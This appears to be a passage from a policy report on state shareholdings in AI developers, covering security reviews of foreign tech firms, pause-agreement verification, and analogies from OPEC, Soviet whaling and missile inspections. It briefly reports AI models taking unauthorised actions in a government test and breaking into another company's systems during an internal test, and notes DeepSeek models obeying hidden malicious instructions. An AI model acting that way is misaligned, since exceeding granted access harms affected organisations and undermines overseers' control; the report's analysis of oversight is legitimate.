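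None of this involved a safety rule, since officials have rarely had to decide whether an Intel product was too dangerous to sell. In October 2024, before the government owned any Intel shares, President Biden signed a law that exempted some subsidised chip factories from federal environmental reviews. Intel's case mainly supports the prediction that a government will find customers for a company it part-owns.

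### How many cases it would take

An older American example shows how a single case can mislead. In 2007, when the government owned no shares in General Motors, the federal road safety agency considered whether to investigate GM cars whose airbags had failed to open in crashes, and decided against it. It made the same decision in 2010, when the government was GM's largest shareholder. GM recalled the cars for faulty ignition switches in February 2014, two months after the government sold its last shares, and eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. Without the 2007 decision and GM's admission that it had hidden the defect from the agency, the later events would look like a regulator protecting the state's investment.

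A convincing test would need many similar decisions about companies the government part-owns and companies it doesn't. Suppose a safety agency's technical staff recommend holding back 20 AI models, half of them from part-owned companies. Ministers follow the advice for 5 of the 10 models from part-owned companies and 8 of the 10 from other companies. If ministers treated both groups identically, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about a third of the time. With 50 models in each group and the same percentages, it would appear less than 1% of the time.

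Few governments will ever make 100 such decisions, so the details of each one matter more. Researchers would need the staff's recommendation before ministers saw it, the final decision, the length of any delay, a record of the company's contacts with officials, and the size and terms of the government's stake at the time. Decisions made just before and just after a government bought its shares would be especially useful, provided the same officials applied the same rule. If the United States took 5% of OpenAI, the handling of GPT-5.6 would serve as the case from before the purchase.

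Some proposed safeguards would make favouritism harder. Non-voting shares would keep ministers from directing the company, but Intel's experience suggests they would not stop ministers from helping it. A law could also state that a public stake does not exempt a company from safety rules or liability for harm. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, asks Congress to define when the government may buy shares and to outlaw conflicts of interest. Anthropic wants release rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules may not be enough, because Fiat and Renault were subject to the same EU limits as Volkswagen and their governments still chose how strictly to enforce them. Requiring regulators to publish their staff's advice whenever ministers overrule it would expose at least some favouritism and begin to create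 the record that is now missing.

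## Standards and security reviews used against foreign competitors

Governments can protect a company by treating it leniently or by treating its foreign competitors strictly. A technical standard or security review can keep a competing product out of the market, delay it or make it more expensive. Ministers can defend almost any such measure on security grounds, and sometimes the security risk is real.

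### How a rule can favour a domestic firm

A standard becomes a barrier when a government makes it compulsory and domestic firms control the technology behind it. Foreign companies must then redesign their products and perhaps pay a local competitor for a licence. A security review can require a company to hand over source code or chip designs, which might leak to its competitors. Even a review that ends in approval delays sales. If an AI model stays competitive for six months and only foreign models must wait three months for clearance, a foreign developer loses half its selling time. A government can also stop public bodies from buying the foreign product, which closes off much of the market in a country where the state owns the banks, phone companies and power grids.

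Three questions help to distinguish protection from a real security concern:

- Has the government stated a specific risk?
- Do domestic firms have to follow the same rule?
- Could a foreign firm comply by changing its product?

One test of whether a security rule is protectionist is whether foreign companies can comply by changing their products. They can comply with a rule that everyone must encrypt customer data, but not with a rule that only domestically owned companies may store it. Failing the test is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove protectionism. If a foreign law forces a company to hand over data, no change to the product will remove the risk, and governments keep some evidence secret to protect their sources. Another useful check is whether countries with no competing firm of their own have taken the same measure.

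### Two Chinese wireless standards

In 2003 China issued WAPI, its own security standard for wireless networks, and planned to make it compulsory for wireless devices from mid-2004. The security problem was real, since researchers had broken the encryption in early Wi-Fi equipment. But the government shared WAPI's secret encryption method with only eleven Chinese companies, some state-linked and some private. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them, and probably share technical details of their own products, to sell in China.

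US cabinet officials objected, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone the WAPI requirement indefinitely. Two months later the international engineering body behind Wi-Fi approved stronger encryption that any manufacturer could use, which suggests fixing Wi-Fi's weak encryption did not require a secret national standard. The International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI in 2006. China submitted it again in 2010 but later withdrew it.

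China had more power over its mobile networks because the state owned all three operators. It wanted a home-grown standard for third-generation (3G) phones, TD-SCDMA, partly so that its companies would pay less to foreign patent holders. The standard's main Chinese developer, Datang, was state-owned but worked with Siemens of Germany, and foreign manufacturers could make equipment for the standard.

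The Chinese government repeatedly delayed issuing 3G licences. The Taipei Times (2007) reported speculation that the domestic technology was not ready. When the licences came in 2009, China Mobile, the largest operator, had to use the domestic standard, TD-SCDMA. Its two competitors received licences for international standards, according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*. By mid-2011, only 6% of China Mobile's customers were using 3G, compared with 14% at China Unicom and 21% at China Telecom.

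Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) puts China Mobile's total spending on the 3G standard, including promotion of compatible phones, at about 200 billion yuan, more than one and a half times its 2013 profit. By late 2014 the company had decided to phase out the network. The experience helped Chinese companies with the next generation of technology, which operators abroad also adopted. But the state had made its own largest phone company pay to support the country's equipment makers, and a private operator would have been harder to persuade.

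### China's reviews of American chips

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China began reviewing products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker that earned more than 10% of its revenue in China, according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023). Seven weeks later the regulator said it had found "relatively serious" risks and warned operators of critical infrastructure not to buy the chips, Fortune (2023) reported. The regulator gave no details of those risks, as JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) notes, so Micron could not show publicly that it had fixed them.

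TechHQ's *China imposes chip sales restrictions against Micron* describes the Micron review as China's most significant retaliation against American chip controls up to that time. The Chinese memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT, which had large state shareholders, stood to gain. So did Samsung and SK Hynix, private South Korean companies that sell similar chips. By October 2025 Micron was preparing to stop selling server chips to data centres in China.

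In July 2025 China's regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 AI chips or turn them off remotely. CTV News reports that Nvidia denied the chips had any such "backdoors", and that the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume only two weeks before the summons. The regulator cited an American bill that would require location tracking in export-controlled chips, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. But Congress had not passed the bill, and it was not evidence that the H20 contained a tracker. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. This one still cast doubt on the H20 and required Nvidia to submit documents.

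The rule that new state-funded data centres must use only Chinese AI chips is easier to judge, because it depends on where a chip comes from and no foreign company can comply by redesigning one. PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia* reports that officials had previously told data centres to buy at least half their chips from domestic manufacturers, and puts state funding for data-centre projects since 2021 at $100 billion. Free Malaysia Today reported that the stricter rule was likely to hurt Intel as well as Nvidia and AMD. The US government was Intel's largest shareholder. Among the Chinese companies that gained, SMIC, which manufactures AI chips, has large state shareholders, while Huawei, which designs them, says it belongs to its employees.

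China also limited imports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 after Washington had approved sales. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by August. The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

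On 16 November, just before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen, the US government issued new restrictions on exports of advanced technology. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia still had American approval for those sales, on which the government collected a 25% tariff. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market.

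American export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, so they do little to protect those firms. They can protect American AI developers by limiting Chinese competitors' computing power, but the US government owned no part of those developers. The government had a claim on revenue from H200 chip sales to China and still tightened the rules, though so few chips were reaching China that it had little revenue to lose.

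### American restrictions on Huawei and DeepSeek

The United States restricted Huawei in stages. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying its equipment. In 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. The communications regulator stopped approving its new equipment in 2022.

American officials warned that Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services, and that Huawei's equipment carries other people's calls and data. Huawei denied that it would spy for the Chinese government. British inspectors who examined its software reported serious flaws in 2019, but did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. The restrictions did not apply to American manufacturers, and Huawei could not escape them by fixing its software. President Trump also said in 2019 that Huawei might be part of a trade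 deal, which is hard to reconcile with treating it purely as a security threat. But Australia had no major network-equipment maker to protect when it banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, which suggests that the security concern was more than an excuse.

Huawei's American competitors, such as Cisco in network equipment and Apple in phones, had no state owner. In mobile networks, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland probably gained the most from American restrictions on Huawei. The Finnish state owned a small part of Nokia, but that gave Washington no financial reason to help the company. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules. The warning helped Nvidia, which also had no state owner.

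US restrictions on DeepSeek are partly a response to how people use its models. Parts of the Commerce Department had banned it from staff devices by March 2025, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. That was more than a year before Chinese state investors became shareholders. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, that bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The order cites the risk of exposing sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

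Other countries are also concerned about DeepSeek. South Korean ministries blocked it on government computers in February 2025. The Czech Republic has no frontier developer to protect, but its cybersecurity agency warned in July 2025 that DeepSeek "almost certainly" collected and stored users' chat histories and device details, according to FDD's *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025).

The American order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. That is more than is needed to keep data from going to China, because agencies could run DeepSeek's open-weight models on American servers. The models also pose a risk unrelated to data collection. In September 2025, testers at NIST, the US standards agency, reported that they were much more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in a task. Downloaded copies have the same weakness. Agencies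 can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an American panel had approved adding DeepSeek and CXMT to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A government that weighs security measures against trade relations will find it hard to convince others that any particular measure is purely about security.

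### Ownership conditions for European cloud services

The EU has argued for years about whether to trust foreign-owned companies with sensitive data. In 2020, its cybersecurity agency drafted a certificate for cloud services. A later draft required providers seeking the highest level to have their headquarters and majority ownership in Europe. EUISS, the EU's security research institute, traces the idea to France, whose national scheme, SecNumCloud, already had similar conditions. The French scheme limits non-EU shareholders to less than 25%, according to ITIF (2025), a think tank that considers it protectionist.

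France's data protection authority, CNIL, warned in *Cloud* (2024) that a provider with an American parent company may have to disclose stored data to American authorities. Keeping the data in Europe does not remove that duty. The ownership condition would have applied to every provider seeking the highest certificate, but an American company could have met it only by giving up control of its European business.

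Governments' positions often followed their industrial ties. Many French companies had invested heavily in meeting SecNumCloud's requirements, while the Netherlands and Poland, which opposed the condition, had agreements with large American providers. Twelve countries eventually opposed it, and the March 2024 draft left it out. American companies held about two-thirds of the European cloud market in 2024, and European providers held 15%.

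The French companies likely to benefit from an ownership rule included both private and partly state-owned ones. The founding family controls OVHcloud, a leading French cloud provider. The state owns about a quarter of Orange, which has set up a cloud venture using Microsoft's technology, and about a quarter of Thales, which has set up one using Google's. Ventures like these let American companies keep selling technology for sensitive work, so an ownership rule may do little to reduce Europe's dependence on those companies.

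In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set four levels of protection for cloud services bought by public bodies. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that no American provider could legally meet the bill's standards, and Peters's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) sets out the technology industry's objections. But in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the bill to change little, partly because it sets a high legal threshold for restricting purchases. In November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the bill as legislation in progress.

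### What state ownership adds

| Measure | Specific risk stated? | Same rule for domestic firms? | Could a foreign firm comply? | Owners of firms likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI | Yes | Yes, but only Chinese firms had the method | Only through a Chinese partner | State-linked and private |
| TD-SCDMA | No, the aims were economic | Yes | Yes, with new products | State-owned Datang and private firms |
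| Micron review | No | No similar public review | No, the faults were secret | State-backed Chinese and private Korean firms |
| H20 summons | Yes | No | Perhaps, by disclosing designs | Partly state-owned SMIC, employee-owned Huawei |
| Chinese data-centre rule | No | No | No | The same |
| Huawei restrictions | Yes | No | No | No American state owner |
| DeepSeek order | Yes | No | Only with an exception | No American state owner |
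| EU ownership condition | Yes | Yes | Only by giving up control | Private and partly state-owned French firms |

The US government restricted Huawei and DeepSeek without holding shares in any company that gained. This is evidence against the claim that a government must own a company before it will use security rules to help it, and it fits the rivalry argument better. Chinese measures more often helped firms with state shareholders, but the state owns so much of Chinese industry that this would probably happen even if officials ignored ownership.

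When a government protects a company, owning the company's customers may matter more than owning the company itself. China could impose the TD-SCDMA mobile standard because it owned the operator, just as Britain and France could place Concordes with airlines they owned. Owning half of an AI developer would not give a government that power over the developer's customers.

A shareholding could also weaken a government's credibility. If the United States owned 5% of OpenAI, an order against DeepSeek would protect the government's own investment as well as its data. Even if officials had the same evidence as before, foreign governments would have another reason to doubt it.

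### Safety rules that only foreigners must meet

A ban on a foreign AI model does not show whether the domestic alternatives are safe. Federal agencies that remove DeepSeek may replace it with an American model that also leaks data or follows hidden instructions. NIST's comparison was more useful for safety because it put American and Chinese models through the same tests. A government could require any model it buys to pass tests like these, regardless of where the developer is based.

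Excluding foreign products also removes the kind of outside check that American approval provided on Airbus. If countries shut out each other's AI models, a developer's own government may be the only one able to hold back a dangerous model, and that government might also be a shareholder in the developer.

Nationality rules can delay even technical standards that everyone could otherwise agree on. The EU's cloud certificate was meant to cover matters such as encryption and malware protection. The dispute over ownership held up the whole scheme, which the EU had still not adopted almost five years after the first draft.

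AI safety standards could run into the same problem between the United States and China. After the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). If American officials later proposed a test for dangerous capabilities at talks with Beijing, and Chinese models failed it more often than American ones, Chinese officials could call it another trade barrier. That would be harder to argue if the United States had already held back its own companies' models for failing the same test.

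## Does state ownership make a pause agreement easier?

By early December 2026, nobody had signed a pause agreement, a deal between states or companies to slow or stop the development of more capable AI, with some way to verify compliance. Leading developers had asked for one, and the United States and China had begun to talk about AI risks. Most of the companies such a deal would bind are privately owned, with little or no government stake. Governments that bought controlling stakes would gain the power to order a pause, but they would also lose more money if development paused.

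### Where the talks stand

In June the developer of Claude called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The essay argues that AI systems may soon be able to design their own successors, and it sets demanding conditions for a credible pause:

- Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions.
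- Each would need to verify that the others had stopped.
- The deal would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw less value in stopping alone, which would mostly change who led. Quartz noted that the company had filed for its stock offering the same week and had earlier retreated from an internal promise to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

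On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow automated AI development if necessary, but did not call for an immediate pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day.

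Small state holdings in Anthropic did not prevent a short pause. Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi all had money in the company when it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August, after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

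American officials were less keen. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that every frontier developer host outside evaluators with employee-like access. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already planning to give them desks, badges and laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to accept them too. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies would not speed up while American ones slowed down.

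President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at three meetings in 2026 but agreed on much less than Amodei had asked for.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump said they had discussed possibly working together on guardrails |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

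Nobody has publicly defined which incidents the two governments should report through the channel or what they would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In early October, Bessent said the United States would propose an incident warning system to China, so the details were evidently still open (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

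At Shenzhen, Trump publicly warned that regulation could hold back innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both leaders thought at least minimal guardrails were good, but that they "didn't get into definitions", in remarks the Danish newspaper B.T. published in translation. Their agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent described the next day in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), limits how armed forces use AI but would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

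### What a controlling owner could do

A government that controls a developer's board can make the company stop training a model without passing a new law. In the United States this would fill a gap, because the June export controls limited who could use Anthropic's finished models but did not stop the company from training another. Congress could create a power to halt training at private companies, but had not done so by December.

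A controlling owner can also find out what the company is doing. The directors it appoints can ask how much computing power each project uses and when the next large training run will begin. A government with that information can make a promise on the company's behalf and notice quickly if the managers break it.

State ownership might also simplify negotiations. Five American and five Chinese developers would form 45 pairs if they all had to check on one another. If each government answered for its own five, only the two governments would have to check on each other. Competition law also makes it harder for private companies to coordinate, and Amodei asked for waivers so that American developers could agree on safety standards without breaking it. A government that controlled all five of its country's developers could give each the same instruction.

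None of these advantages strictly requires ownership. Governments regularly sign treaties that bind private companies and then pass laws to make the companies comply. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed would see much of what a government director sees. Chinese officials could already order a developer such as DeepSeek to stop, whoever owned it. Xi could therefore carry out China's side of a deal without the state buying more shares, whereas an American president would probably need a new law or control of the companies.

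### What a controlling owner would give up

A pause, like any delay, would lower the value of a government's shares in a developer. The loss might be limited, because the developer could keep selling its existing models and save the cost of training new ones. If every competitor paused too, none would lose customers to a newer model. But investors have paid prices that assume growth, and a long pause would give them reason to doubt it.

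A pause could also hurt the government's prestige, and that loss is harder to measure. A president who had praised the government's investment would have to explain why the company had paused its work. The race models predict the same problem, since a state that values winning more gives up more safety to win.

State ownership would also make inspection less independent. A government that catches a private developer breaking a limit can punish the company and report the breach to the other side, but a government that controls the developer would be reporting itself. Bessent said in September that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He could say this easily because the government did not own the company that would be responsible for any accident.

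A government can also classify its developer's work. Private companies keep secrets too, but their employees can resign and talk. In September, two researchers who had left Anthropic publicly accused AI companies of taking irresponsible risks. Staff at a classified laboratory could go to prison for revealing much of what an inspector would want to know. But some of the secrecy exists without state ownership. Both governments test AI models for offensive hacking, possibly for use against each other, which makes it hard for either to call for restraint, as Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) observed in May.

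Government shareholdings in AI developers could make a proposal to pause look self-interested. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted how soon Anthropic called for a pause after filing for its stock offering. A pause that freezes developers in place benefits whoever is ahead. If the US government owned part of the leading developers and then proposed a pause, Chinese officials could suspect it of protecting its investment. Some Americans already doubt China's motives too. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted before a summit that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on export controls.

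### A 5% stake without votes

A 5% stake without votes would bring almost none of the advantages of control. The government could not order a halt, would have no director to examine the training schedule, and would still need the company's consent or a law before promising anything to China. Officials might learn a little more through informal briefings like Intel's.

A small passive stake would have weaker versions of the same disadvantages. The government would lose some money in a pause, though much less than the tax it might expect from the company over time, and foreign governments would have another reason to question its motives. The stake would not give the government any new power to classify the company's work. On balance, it would make a pause agreement slightly harder, though much less so than the rivalry Bessent described.

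### Oil quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production limits for its members since 1982. Most of their oil belongs to state companies, so the governments that accept the quotas can also order the cuts. They also have a financial reason to cooperate, because lower production raises the price for all of them. A pause in AI development would not guarantee a similar reward. OPEC should therefore be one of the best places to see whether state control makes limits easy to keep.

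In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan reports that OPEC members exceeded their production quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Countries that joined OPEC did not noticeably restrict their production afterwards. Colgan concluded that OPEC did not work as a cartel for most of this period, and that members valued it partly for the diplomatic prestige it gave them.

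Under oil quotas, each government earned more by selling extra oil while the others held back. State control let governments obey their quotas, but the money from breaking them went straight into their budgets. A state-owned AI developer would face a similar temptation if it could train a better model while its rivals kept their promise to pause.

OPEC had poor information about its members' production, and it also had no formal way to punish cheating. In the mid-1980s it hired a Dutch accounting firm to check production, but some governments withheld the records the auditors needed. Oil traders could still count tankers, so everyone knew roughly who was cheating. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, eventually lost patience and raised its own output in 1985, and the price of oil fell by more than half within a year. Inspectors at an AI company would likewise achieve little if the other side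 could not act on what they found.

Kazakhstan offers a comparison with private ownership. It belongs to OPEC+, the wider group that has set oil production limits since 2016. In March 2025 it exceeded its quota by more than 300,000 barrels a day. Its energy minister said the government could not cut production at the three largest fields because foreign companies controlled them. The state oil company owns 20% of the largest, Tengiz, while Chevron and ExxonMobil together own 75%. This supports the argument that a government needs control to keep a promise, and that a minority stake may not provide it. But the minister also said that national interests came first, so the foreign companies may have been partly an excuse. Iraq also repeatedly exceeded its quota in the same period, even though its state owns its oil.

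Governments have also restrained private oil producers. In the early 1930s a Texas commission limited how much oil each well could produce, and many owners ignored the limits. The governor sent in the National Guard, and in 1935 Congress banned interstate sales of oil produced above the limits. The system then worked for decades. Texas did not own the wells, but it had a law, inspectors and a penalty that producers feared.

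### The Soviet whaling fleet

Soviet whaling is a closer match for a state that inspects its own company and keeps the results secret. The International Whaling Commission, founded under a 1946 treaty, limited catches and banned the killing of some species. Factory ships had to carry inspectors, but each government appointed those for its own fleet. The Soviet state owned the ships, employed the inspectors and sent the catch reports to the commission.

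Many of the reports were false. The marine biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales in the twentieth century and left about 180,000 of them, or one in three, unreported. The gap was much wider for some species. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere but reported only 2,710.

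Profit does not explain this well, because the crews wasted much of what they caught. Soviet planners set production targets for the fleets and raised them when crews did well, and crews earned bonuses for exceeding them. Scientists on the ships recorded the true catches, and some saved copies, but the authorities kept the records secret. The outside world learned of the fraud only in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, revealed it.

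In the early 1950s, a private whaling fleet owned by the Greek businessman Aristotle Onassis and sailing under Panama's flag also broke the rules by killing undersized whales and hunting out of season. Its crew could talk to foreigners without fear of their own government, and Norwegian competitors collected statements from former crew members. The competitors published the evidence within a few years, whereas the Soviet violations stayed secret for more than four decades.

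From the 1950s, the members of the commission discussed putting foreign observers on one another's ships, and they did so in 1972. Soviet catches of protected whales then fell sharply, although smaller violations continued until the end of the decade. The observers are the obvious explanation for part of the fall, because the owner, the managers and the planning system had not changed. But by 1972 the fleets had also killed so many whales that large illegal catches were harder to make. Many of the observers on Soviet ships came from Japan, another whaling country with little wish for stricter controls.

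### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Anthropic cites as a precedent, shows how inspection can work when one side's factory belongs to the state and the other's is private. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet state's missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued for another ten years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

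Without inspectors, a treaty may rely on little more than trust. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union then built a huge secret weapons programme. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, a state organisation that officially made civilian medicines. Private ownership can also hinder inspection. In 2001 the US government rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly because it feared inspectors would expose the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies. AI developers guard their training methods just as closely.

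AI would be harder to inspect than missiles because, as Anthropic acknowledges in its essay, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many other uses. A large data centre is easy to find because it uses as much electricity as a city, but an inspector outside can't tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Someone would need to examine the company's internal records, and perhaps software on the chips. Even the aircraft subsidy agreements, which only required tracking money, gave neither side that kind of access.

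An invented example shows when ownership would make the difference. Suppose a state gains 10 if it secretly continues training and nobody finds out. If the other side finds out, it resumes its own training and imposes sanctions, which costs the cheating state 30. Cheating pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below:

gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

If a stake in the developer raises the gain from cheating to 20, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

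| Chance of detection | State without a stake | State with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cheats | Cheats |
| 30% | Complies | Cheats |
| 50% | Complies | Complies |

With these numbers, ownership matters only when the chance of detection is between 25% and 40%. Below that range inspection fails whoever owns the company, and above it inspection works in both cases. The example leaves out the possibility that the state could use its control of the company to keep inspectors away. Soviet whaling suggests that this may matter more than the size of the gain. The result also depends on the assumed loss of 30, and OPEC's members could usually expect to lose very little.

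### Evidence from a future agreement

The historical cases suggest that outside inspection matters more than who the owner is, but each has other explanations, and none involved a product like AI. An agreement that covered both state-controlled and private developers, with the same inspectors and penalties, would provide better evidence. If both groups broke the limits about equally often, and both did so less once inspectors arrived, inspection would matter more than ownership. If state-controlled developers still broke the limits more often, or their governments kept inspectors out, ownership would be a serious problem in its own right.

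Researchers could start studying this question before anyone agrees to a pause. Once outside evaluators are working at OpenAI and Anthropic, other governments could offer those evaluators the same access to state-owned developers, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute or Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. A refusal on national security grounds would suggest how a state-owned American developer might behave, and it would be stronger evidence if private companies in the same country had agreed to give access.

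The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could provide another way to test whether state ownership hinders a pause. DeepSeek has several state-linked investors, while other Chinese developers have fewer or none. If China reported a dangerous failure at DeepSeek as promptly as one at those companies, the state's shareholdings would seem less likely to obstruct a pause. To make this comparison, American investigators would need an independent way to learn of incidents that China had not reported.
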